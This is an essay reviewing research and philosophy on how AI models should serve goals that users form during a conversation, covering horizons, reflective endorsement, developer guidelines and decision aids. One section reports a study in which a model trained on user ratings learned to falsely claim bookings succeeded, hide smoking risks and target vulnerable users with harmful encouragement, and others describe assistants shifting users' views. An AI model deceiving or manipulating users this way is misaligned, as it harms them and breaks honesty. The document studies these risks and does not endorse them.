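A shorter horizon can help limit an assistant's influence on users. The assistant has no chance to learn kinds of influence that take many steps, and no reason to use kinds that lower its reward at first and can't make up the loss within a few steps. But a short horizon also leaves out harms that arrive late. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

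Longer horizons make slow influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove this for real-time scoring in a simple setting where the person has two sets of standards and can't go back after changing. If the person's long-run average score per step can be higher with the change than without it, then influencing the person is the best policy over any sufficiently long horizon. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait might therefore learn to make its users addicted.

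Sometimes influence pays only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. The totals are:

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 |

Extending the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the person, and so would cutting it from 20 to 10. No general rule for shortening or lengthening horizons would avoid both mistakes. With final scoring, even the shortest horizon fails in Bob's case.

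It can also be hard to tell how far ahead an AI system is in effect planning. A recommender might choose one video at a time, picking whichever it predicts will lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining this recommender on the results, it can in principle learn the same strategy as a system that plans the whole session.

### Advice that moved people's rankings

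Bob is invented, so supporting the objection also requires evidence that assistants can change what real people want. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested this in *Annie, Are You Okay?* with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, and then ranked them again. The data came from real companies, and none was an obvious favourite.

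The assistant argued for one of the six possible rankings, which the software assigned in rotation regardless of what the participant thought. For half of the participants, the assistant tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income and age. This tailoring did not affect the recommended ranking or the evidence about the companies.

Of the participants who heard personalised arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Personalised arguments also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the assistant's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Rahman and colleagues separately tested an assistant that matched its style of speech to the participant's personality, but this had no reliable effect on rankings.

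People in choice-blindness experiments mostly miss the switch, but these participants noticed the personalisation and their rankings still moved. On seven-point scales, those who heard personalised arguments gave higher ratings for how much the advice drew on their situation (5.57, against 3.39) and how much it had influenced them (5.20, against 4.46). They didn't rate the assistant as detectably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct, so a developer who looked only at those three ratings would have missed the effect.

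Personalisation did not affect every measure. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, these ratings had shifted about 27 points in favour of the assistant's first choice over its last, with or without personalised arguments. The software assigned the rankings without regard to participants' views, so changes of mind for unrelated reasons should roughly have cancelled out. Most of the shift therefore probably came from talking to an assistant that was arguing for a ranking.

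Similar people moved towards different rankings because the software rotated which ranking it gave each assistant to defend. If developers tried to serve the final goal by scoring each assistant on how well its advice matched the participant's final ranking, they would reward it for persuading the participant to accept a ranking that the software had picked without considering that person.

The experiment is limited evidence about goals. Participants had no money at stake and ranked the companies again straight after the conversation, so the changes may not have lasted. They also presumably wanted a good long-term investment throughout, so the assistant changed which company they preferred but not their underlying aim.

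### Opinions that moved while people wrote

Experiments with writing assistants have been larger, but they measure opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an assistant set up to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the opinion the assistant favoured.

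In 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reported a similar result from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Warning people about the bias made little difference.

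*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone accepting a claim they disagree with. Participants took up only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had selected the ideas they chose from. The study can't establish that this selection caused their opinions to change, and a more neutral assistant might have less effect. Still, the same kind of selection could affect users' goals. The woman with the resignation letter could weigh shorter hours carefully and honestly but never consider a transfer because the assistant didn't mention one.

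People can change their opinions during a conversation without changing what they want from it. A student who comes to think better of social media may still want the same essay. The most direct evidence from people about changes in goals is Yang's role-playing experiment, in which a substituted letter led more participants to want to suspend an investment they had decided to cancel.

### Models trained to please simulated users

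*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies whether training can teach a model to change what users want. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

In one setting, simulated users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They tended to give the model bad ratings when it admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather, because users who no longer wanted a ticket had no reason to complain about not getting one.

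In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It learned to influence users this way even though the conversations lasted only two turns.

The model could also be selective. In therapy-like conversations, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would be unlikely to reveal this. Mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations both had limited success, and the filtering sometimes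 led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these tactics, and they call the smoking example unrealistic. Their results show what a model can learn if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do. Together with the experiments on people, these results give the objection some empirical support, although no study here has trained an assistant on real users' final satisfaction and then measured how their goals changed.

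### When the influence was helpful

Helpful assistants influence people too. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, worry that small effects of AI use could add up over time, and note that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. They also stress that a change in a user isn't in itself evidence of harm, because people often give advice to change someone's beliefs or actions.

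Carroll and colleagues' examples support this. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so final scoring favours nudging her, by 100 to 10 in the first step, just as it favours converting Bob. Anyone who rejects Bob's final goal only because the AI system caused it must also reject Diana's wish to exercise. When Carroll and colleagues required an AI system to let people's standards develop exactly as they would have without it, the best policy in most of their examples was to do nothing. Any workable limit on influence would have to be less strict.

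The assistant influenced the woman with the resignation letter when it mentioned shorter hours. If that influence disqualified her final goal, the assistant would have had to withhold an option she would have wanted to know about. It told her the truth, and she asked how shorter hours would work, had time to think, and could have gone back to the letter. These are good reasons to write the email she asked for, even though she would not have wanted it without the assistant.

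But suppose developers had trained the assistant on ratings from the end of each conversation, and it had learned that people who decide to resign finish the conversation anxious, while people who decide to put up with their jobs finish it relieved. The assistant tells her that everyone is exhausted by Friday and that she is lucky to like her work. An hour later she wants neither the letter nor a four-day week, and she gives the conversation the highest rating. The final-reward objective would count this as a success, even if she regretted it a month later.

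## Serving what the user would endorse on reflection

If the assistant talks the woman with the resignation letter into putting up with her job and she later regrets it, her regret suggests judging the assistant by her *reflective endorsement*, meaning her approval of a goal after considering it. This includes both approval she actually gives and approval she would give if she thought the matter through.

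This standard seems to distinguish between cases that final scoring treats the same. After careful thought, Diana would probably be glad of the nudge to exercise, while Bob would probably regret becoming a believer. How well the standard works depends on who approves and when.

### Before, afterwards or with better information

*Prior endorsement* is agreement the user gives before a goal forms. Someone who signs up for a wine-tasting course accepts that the teacher will change what they like. A user might ask an assistant to argue with them whenever they make excuses about exercise. The assistant hasn't yet had a chance to produce this agreement itself. But people can agree in advance only to changes they can roughly describe. The woman could have said in her first message that she was open to alternatives to resigning, but she couldn't have endorsed a four-day week if it hadn't occurred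 to her.

*Later endorsement* is approval that the user gives on looking back. Nobody has to guess at it, but the assistant may have changed the user by then. Carroll and colleagues point out that if Alice's assistant soothes away her worries about fast food, she ends up endorsing its influence, although the outcome might have horrified her at the start. Waiting longer helps if the soothing wears off or a blood test alarms her, but not if the change lasts. Endorsement can also depend on when the user is asked. The woman might be glad of her four-day week in June, regret it when her rent goes up in September, and be glad again by Christmas.

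*Hypothetical endorsement* is the approval the user would give with better information and clearer thinking. An assistant can try to apply this standard before it acts, even if the user has said nothing relevant. Both the goal the user began with and the one they ended with can fail the standard. But because the user never gives this approval, someone else has to work out what they would approve.

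The three kinds of endorsement can conflict, as Carroll and colleagues' examples show:

| | Approves beforehand | Approves afterwards | Would approve with better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, whom the system turns into a believer | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Diana, whom the trainer nudges to exercise | No | Yes | Probably |
| Derek, whom the assistant pushes to become a poet | Yes | No | Unclear |

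Bob and Diana differ only in the last column, so separating them requires a judgement that neither has made.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of how people can endorse some of their desires and not others. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes *first-order* desires, such as wanting a drug, from *second-order* desires, which are about other desires. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally, but one wants to act on his wish to stop instead of the craving, while the other is happy to have the craving. Frankfurt thought that when the unwilling addict gives in, he is in an important sense moved by a force other than his own will.

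Alice resembles the unwilling addict when she asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Frankfurt's distinction explains why the assistant might favor a weaker want of hers over a stronger one. It also suggests that an assistant could usefully ask which of two conflicting wants the user would rather act on.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so we still need a reason why it should take priority over a first-order one. We could ask whether Alice wants to want to be healthy, then whether she endorses that desire too, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire. This works for Alice if she has made such a commitment, but it works less well for someone whose goal is still forming, because that person could commit to any of several goals, and an assistant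 can influence the commitment as well as the goal. If an assistant praised ambitious people for an hour, the woman might wish she wanted a promotion.

### The better-informed adviser

Peter Railton's account relies on information instead of levels of desire. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full information about his body and circumstances and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. What is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. In this case, he would want himself to want clear fluids.

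Railton makes the better-informed self an adviser because what that self wants for itself may not suit the person who needs help. For example, someone who knows everything has no wish to look anything up, but might well advise an ignorant traveller to see a doctor.

The account works well for mistaken beliefs. If the woman would lose a bonus by leaving before March, an adviser who knew this would probably tell her to wait, even though she asked for the letter today. The account is harder to apply when she is choosing between ways of life, because the adviser needs to know what each would be like for her.

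David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that knowing what a life is like may require first-hand experience of it, and considers two ways an adviser could get that experience. The adviser might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. A sheltered religious life, for example, would feel different to someone who remembered a hundred worldly ones. Or the adviser might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but it isn't clear that anyone could then keep them all in mind and compare them fairly.

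In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati added that how people appreciate an experience depends partly on their character, so a shy person and a sociable one would experience a quiet evening alone differently. An adviser able to appreciate every possible life might have to be so different from the woman that she would have little reason to accept the advice.

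A defender can reply that the adviser needs only some of the information. An assistant helping someone choose a sweater can ask what the shopper would want if they knew how the fabric washes and whether it itches. This is a good reply for small choices, and for larger ones where a single fact decides the matter, as the lost bonus might. But someone then has to decide which facts to include, and that decision can determine the advice.

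### Reflection as another elicitation

Asking people to reflect is itself a form of elicitation, which creates a special problem for constructed preferences:

1. Any reflection that a person could carry out considers things in some order and describes them in some way.
2. If a person's goal is still forming, the order and the descriptions can affect which goal the person ends up endorsing.
3. The facts about the person don't always single out one order and one set of descriptions as the right ones.
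4. So for some people there is no single goal that they would endorse on reflection.

One could resist premise 1 by imagining a mind that takes in everything at once, but Sobel's objection makes it doubtful that such a mind could still judge as the user would, and an assistant couldn't consult it anyway. A more realistic reply is that people can go back over the options until their view stops changing. This should remove some effects of where they started, but the same person could still settle on different options. The woman might favor a four-day week more each time she rereads her notes about being tired, and a transfer more each time she rereads her notes about money.

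Premise 2 needs evidence that order and framing still matter after people reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They gave professional philosophers and other academics moral puzzles about saving lives, varying the order and the wording. Both affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. A forced delay, during which participants were encouraged to think about different versions of the case, didn't reduce the effects, and neither did expertise in the issues involved.

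This is good evidence that a pause and an instruction to think are not enough. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people think about their own jobs for a week, because the puzzles were about strangers and the delay was short. Kahneman's informal observations also suggest that the result depends on the question. People tended to give the same answer about the lost theatre ticket whichever version they considered first.

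Some ways of reflecting are plainly worse than others, and this is the usual objection to premise 3. We can exclude any that include a lie, leave out an important option or take place when the woman is too tired to think clearly. She may also have her own views about how to think, such as wanting to hear the facts about money first. These restrictions rule out some ways of reflecting but may still leave more than one. For example, it would be hard to object to her hearing about transfers before shorter hours, or the other way round.

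The best reply to the whole argument accepts its conclusion but points out that some results are the same in every reasonable order of considering the options. Suppose the woman considers a four-day week, a transfer and immediate resignation, in any of the six possible orders. She rejects resignation in all six because of the bonus, and chooses whichever of the other two comes first. She then endorses the four-day week in three orders and the transfer in three. What she would endorse on reflection doesn't settle which of these two the assistant should recommend, but it is a reason not to write the resignation letter without mentioning the bonus.

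Eliezer Yudkowsky built a similar limit into *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. The system would act only where people improved in these ways would come to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a related test for individuals. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. They find that the test may permit only inaction. This happens with both Bob and Diana, because the test rejects any policy that the believer or the tired Diana would rate as worse than doing nothing.

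Limiting the test to reasonable reflection removes the believer's veto, provided that someone can explain what is wrong with how Bob came to believe. It is less clear whether this also removes tired Diana's veto, since she may have good reasons for wanting to rest. Excluding more ways of reflecting means the remaining ones will agree more often, but it also makes the result depend more on whoever chose the exclusions.

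### Better off, as judged by themselves

Behavioural economists have had much the same dispute about public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a school cafeteria where the arrangement of the food affects what students choose. The manager has to arrange it somehow, so there is no neutral option. Thaler and Sunstein recommend arrangements that make people better off "as judged by themselves", which leaves open whether people judge before the nudge, after it, or under ideal conditions.

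In *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (2018), Sunstein tried to clarify the criterion in the title. In some cases, people already have clear preferences and a nudge helps satisfy them, as a navigation app does for a driver who knows the destination. In others, people admit they lack self-control and a nudge helps them overcome this. In still others, people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or the nudge itself produces the preference they judge by afterwards. Sunstein accepts that his criterion gives no unique answer in this last group. He suggests looking directly at people's welfare, or at what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively.

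The woman's choice between a four-day week and a transfer could easily be a case of this last kind. The assistant could look at what informed people pick, but that would tell it what other people prefer. If 70% of exhausted employees prefer shorter hours, the assistant has a reason to mention shorter hours, but not much reason to think she would endorse them.

Sugden replied to Sunstein in the same journal that year, doubting that people ask for help with self-control as often as Sunstein supposes. Someone who orders cake and says they really ought to eat better may be voicing a mild regret, without wanting the café to hide the cakes. If so, treating the remark as their considered judgement means choosing for them between the regret and the desire for cake. Sugden's own standard concerns people's opportunities instead of their preferences.

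In a deeper criticism, *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that psychology gives no support for assuming that people would have coherent preferences if they made no errors of attention, memory or self-control. Economists who want to correct people's mistakes often make this assumption, treating a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner, who has ordinary human feelings but never lacks information or self-control and never reasons badly. SuperReasoner might still feel more like having cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and because that feeling isn't an error, removing errors wouldn't remove the effect.

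In his reply *On the Econ Within* (2016), Daniel Hausman argued that economists can correct for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for mistakes such as misreading a price. The disagreement matters more in cases like the Las Vegas bets, where it isn't clear whether the gamblers' mistake is the choice they made or the price they gave.

### The privileged-reward objective

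Carroll and colleagues' formal version of hypothetical endorsement is the *privileged-reward objective*:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here θ* is the cognitive state that designers consider right for judging what happens. The objective scores every step by the standards of someone in that state, whatever the user thinks at the time. Since θ* never changes, *independence* and *authority* hold, as they do in the fixed-goal model.

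They see nothing wrong with this objective if its designers pick a θ* that leads to good behaviour. The difficulty is picking one, because the formula works equally well with normal Bob or Bob the believer as θ*. Frankfurt and Railton can be read as offering ways to pick θ*. But if several reasonable reflections lead to different goals, each goal is a candidate for θ*, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

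Carroll and colleagues compare the objective to Yudkowsky's proposal and to methods that correct for cognitive biases when inferring what someone wants. Such corrections face the problem Infante and colleagues describe. To correct a player's price for the $ bet, a programmer must first decide that the player's choices are more reliable than their prices.

Even with the right θ*, the assistant would still have some incentive to influence the user. If θ* is Derek's state while he longs to be a poet, the objective still rewards pushing him into a life he will hate. The objective also doesn't automatically give the assistant a reason to help users reach θ* themselves. If the woman's better-informed self would favour a transfer and wouldn't care about being consulted, an assistant could score well by sending the transfer request without explaining anything to her. She could reasonably complain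 that she never agreed to it, even if she would have agreed once better informed.

### What developers say they want

The two developers with the best-known public guidelines combine several of these standards. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, the lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, list five things that a helpful model should consider:

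- *Immediate desires* are the outcomes the user is asking for, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally".
- *Final goals* are the deeper aims behind a request, such as wanting a whole program to work when asking about one bug. They are not what the user wants when the conversation ends.
- *Background desiderata* are standards the user might never think to mention, such as keeping to the same programming language.
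- *Autonomy* is the user's right to decide matters within their own life. Claude can object to a way of fixing a bug but should then try to fix it as the user wishes.
- *Wellbeing* includes the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests.

In the guidance on dependence, Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude if it is the kind that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can do all the work. This changes if the person has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

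The user's hypothetical endorsement here applies to a way of using the assistant, not to every goal the user forms. Under its guidelines, Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous. That should limit how often Claude overrides a request because of what a better-informed user might say.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives more weight to instructions. In the October 2025 version, models should consider the intent behind a request and the user's long-term goals, but never pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, a model can help someone work out how to approach a difficult colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. It may politely push back against a request that seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting the user's "final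 decisions".

A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one of equal authority if the two conflict. Under a literal reading of this rule, Alice's request for fast food would cancel her earlier instruction to refuse it, though the model could remind her of that instruction. The model would also give the woman her email about a four-day week. If it's unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant.

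In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it emphasises instructions because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. It doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society. It also says it aims to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone still has to decide which time on site is beneficial, and users' ratings may not be a reliable guide.

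OpenAI handles emotional reliance with a rule, while Anthropic relies on a judgement about whether the user would endorse it on reflection. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision added a section that discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the highest level of authority, so users can't override it, even after careful thought. The revisions OpenAI lists for December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concern teenagers, false premises and models' descriptions of their own limits.

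Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as they intend. Their guidance on interpreting requests also doesn't settle what a model should do when equally good conversations would lead the same user to endorse different goals. Anthropic's advice to ask for clarification helps if the user already has an answer, but if they don't, the question helps shape the answer they form.

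### Regret and approval in real conversations

The best large-scale evidence on whether users later approve comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. One language model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

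Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so most of the results concern only the potential for such harm. The most common severe potential was for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The potential for harm was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. So the risk was highest in the kinds of conversation where people are most likely to be working out what they want.

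Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that the harm had happened:

| Kind of harm | Share of conversations | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against one's values | 0.018% | Regret over a message the assistant had drafted |
| Adopting distorted beliefs | 0.048% | Stating a false belief or acting on it |
| Making value judgements that aren't one's own | None found | Regret or resentment |

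In the first group, people sent AI-written messages to partners, relatives or former partners and came back upset, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had accepted the wording when they sent it, so a rating taken then would not have shown the problem.

In the second group, most people expressed continued belief instead of regret. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Like Bob, they seemed to endorse the influence afterwards. A standard based on later endorsement would count many of these conversations as successes.

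Ratings show the same difference. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which users had adopted distorted beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but this is partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the users' regret.

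The study probably underestimates the rates of actual harm. Each transcript covers one conversation, so the study misses anyone who regretted a message and never came back to say so, such as the woman who, a month later, regrets staying in her job. The ratings are also imprecise. The model's ratings were within one level of human raters' ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The results cover one company's assistant, and nobody knows how the same users would have felt about a different reply.

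Regret is also an unreliable sign that someone's values were betrayed. Sharma and colleagues treat values as deep principles that each person has to discover. But if someone sends a cold message to a sister and regrets it, they may have valued the relationship all along, or they may have had no settled view about how to treat her until they saw her reply. Their regret shows that they now disapprove of the message, which matters in either case, but it doesn't show what they valued when they sent it.

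*People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports a longer-term study by the UK AI Security Institute, a randomised trial with more than 2,000 people in the UK. Participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and about three-quarters later reported following its advice. Weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group who had chatted casually with it.

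People can follow advice without endorsing it, and these people were reporting their own behavior. The lack of benefit doesn't show that they regretted following the advice, since someone can be glad to have had a difficult talk with a partner without feeling any happier. People also don't seem to follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a review of this research, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that the AI system had justified badly.

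Researchers could study endorsement more directly by asking people before the conversation what they want, and asking a month later whether they approve of what they came to want. At the follow-up, they could show half the participants the reasonable options that their conversation had left out. If the woman still preferred her four-day week after reading about transfers, her endorsement would mean more than it did when shorter hours were the only alternative she had heard about.

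## Judging how a goal was formed instead of which goal was met

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter would endorse a four-day week after one fair conversation and a transfer after another. Her initial goal, her final goal and her considered approval give the assistant no reason to choose one conversation over the other. Under a *process standard*, we instead judge whether the assistant helped her form a goal in a good way, and accept whichever goal she forms. This standard suits people whose goals are still open, but not a traveller who has to be in Leeds by nine and needs the right train, however good the conversation was.

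McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that constructing preferences isn't irrational in itself, and that the issue is whether people do it reasonably. Most of the difficulty is in defining what counts as reasonable.

### Architects and archaeologists

An early attempt to judge how a goal was formed came from research on environmental damage. US law makes polluters pay for harm to lakes and wildlife, which have no market price, so economists ask people how much they would pay to protect them. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) argues that people care strongly about such things but have no dollar figure in mind.

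In one experiment, people rated the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes as multiples of a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, yet both gave nearly the same multiples. An alcohol-related death averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, which implies a value of $910,000 or $8,900. People agreed about which deaths were worse, but their dollar values depended almost entirely on the standard they were given.

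Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should work like architects instead of archaeologists. An archaeologist uncovers what is already there, whereas an architect builds something and has to be able to defend the design. With no existing price to check a result against, they judge a survey by its procedure, using five criteria:

| A good procedure | The error it guards against |
|---|---|
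| Covers each thing people value separately | People simplify a complex question and overlook things they care about |
| Asks what something is worth, not what they would pay | People refuse to answer or say zero, as 35% did in one study although they valued cleaner air |
| Leaves out considerations that are irrelevant to the decision | Anger at a careless company raises the price of a lake, although the law ignores blame when valuing it |
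| Takes facts from experts and values from the people affected | People have to guess at the science |
| Asks the question that the decision depends on | Residents say what they could afford, although the polluter will pay |

To meet these criteria, they propose four steps:

1. *Structure the problem.* Groups with different interests, such as environmental campaigners and local businesses, list what they value about the lake. This makes it harder for the survey's designers to miss something.
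2. *Assess the values.* People score each item from 0 to 100 and say how much the items matter relative to each other. If A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst checks that A matters eight times as much as C. This exposes contradictions.
3. *Calculate the total.* The analyst combines the scores and converts them to dollars using an item with a known price, such as a ton of fish. Nobody has to price the whole lake in their head.
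4. *Vary the numbers.* The analyst changes the scores and weights to see whether the answer depends on one shaky judgement.

An assistant could do something similar on a small scale by asking the woman about rest, money and her friends at work before asking which job she wants. Passing the consistency check doesn't show that the starting point was sound, though, because the people in Ariely and colleagues' experiments were also consistent with themselves after starting from an arbitrary price.

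Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, also compare the work to architecture and call for a "building code", a set of guidelines for avoiding faults while people construct their preferences. The guidelines must differ depending on whether the purpose is design or prediction. For Gregory and colleagues' lake, a survey meant to predict a public vote should include anything that will sway voters, even anger at the company, but one meant to set damages should leave that anger out. Similarly, a developer who wants to predict what the woman will click on needs to reproduce her biases, while one who wants to help her decide should try to reduce them.

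*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a trial of parts of this approach, in which two managers of oyster habitats learned the methods, practised on a familiar decision and then applied them to their own problem. Their answers seemed free of the prominence effect, the tendency to give the most important feature extra weight when choosing, though a trial with two people can't establish much.

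*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) provides stronger evidence for showing people trade-offs. In the study, 84 students formed preferences about unpleasant noises that earned them points towards their pay. Some students faced real trade-offs, such as whether to accept a louder noise for more points. Others chose between identical noises, one of which earned fewer points, and the rest read about the noises or listened to them without choosing. The students who faced trade-offs formed stable preferences fastest. A stable preference isn't necessarily a good one, but someone who has weighed the downsides of a choice is less likely to be surprised by them later.

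### Decision aids in medicine

Medicine has tested process standards far more thoroughly. Patients often face choices with no "correct" medical option, such as whether to have a screening test (*The Meaning of Screening*, 2026). A *decision aid* is a pamphlet, video or website that explains the decision, describes each option's benefits and harms, and helps patients work out what matters most to them.

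Many aids include an exercise for that last part. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) lists more than a dozen types. Patients might rank what matters to them, divide a fixed number of points between the features of a treatment, or say how many years of life they would give up to avoid a poor state of health. In *multicriteria decision analysis*, they rate each feature and a program calculates which option best fits the ratings.

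Researchers judge such a choice by whether it was informed and whether it matched the patient's values, because they can't score it by whether it was medically correct. *Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes* (2009) gives these as the two core features of an informed choice. If a man understands a cancer test and cares most about avoiding unnecessary treatment, declining the test counts as a good decision even if he later develops cancer. The same choice would not count as good if he made it without knowing what the test does.

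By this measure, the aids work fairly well. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. People who received an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those receiving usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values. For example, if 40 in 100 people would do so with usual care, 70 in 100 would with an aid. People who received an aid also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician.

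The result for matching values is less certain than the others. Cochrane's plain-language summary of the review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, rates confidence in it as moderate because only 21 of the trials reported it.

The exercises themselves seem to help a little. Witteman and colleagues found that they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by four percentage points, compared with aids or other materials without an explicit exercise. Multicriteria decision analysis did best, perhaps partly because it tells patients which option fits their ratings, and researchers may then use similar ratings to judge the match.

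A more basic problem is that someone has to elicit the values too. If an exercise led every patient to say that comfort mattered most, and they all chose the most comfortable treatment, every choice would match the patient's stated values. The measure therefore can't detect an aid that pushes values and choices in the same direction. An earlier review from 2013, also called *Clarifying values*, reported a continuing debate about whether these exercises improve decisions at all. The later trials show that the exercises help people choose in line with their stated values, which settles only part of that debate.

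### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* turns the process standard into mathematics. The AI system still tries to improve the user's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's different kinds of preference, as when someone works longer hours to support a family and ends up neglecting them.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how much the user, looking back at the end, would want the interaction to have gone differently.
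- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors behind the user's preferences do not grow on average.
- *Empowerment* requires the AI system to favour keeping the user's options open when it is unsure what the user wants.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far the AI system can move the user's preferences.

The endorsement constraint uses the preferences that the user has at the end, so an assistant could satisfy it by changing them. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent this. It compares the user's expected preferences under the AI system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

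Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

Here θ_t is the user's preference state at step t, E is an average over the ways the interaction might go, and d measures the distance between the two averages. The policy must satisfy two conditions:

Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

B is the limit on total influence, and δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any one step. Suppose the woman's wish for a four-day week would stay at 2 out of 10 without the assistant, but rises from 2 to 3, 5 and then 6 over four turns with it. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. If B is 10 and δ_max is 3, the assistant stays within the total limit but exceeds the per-step limit on the last turn.

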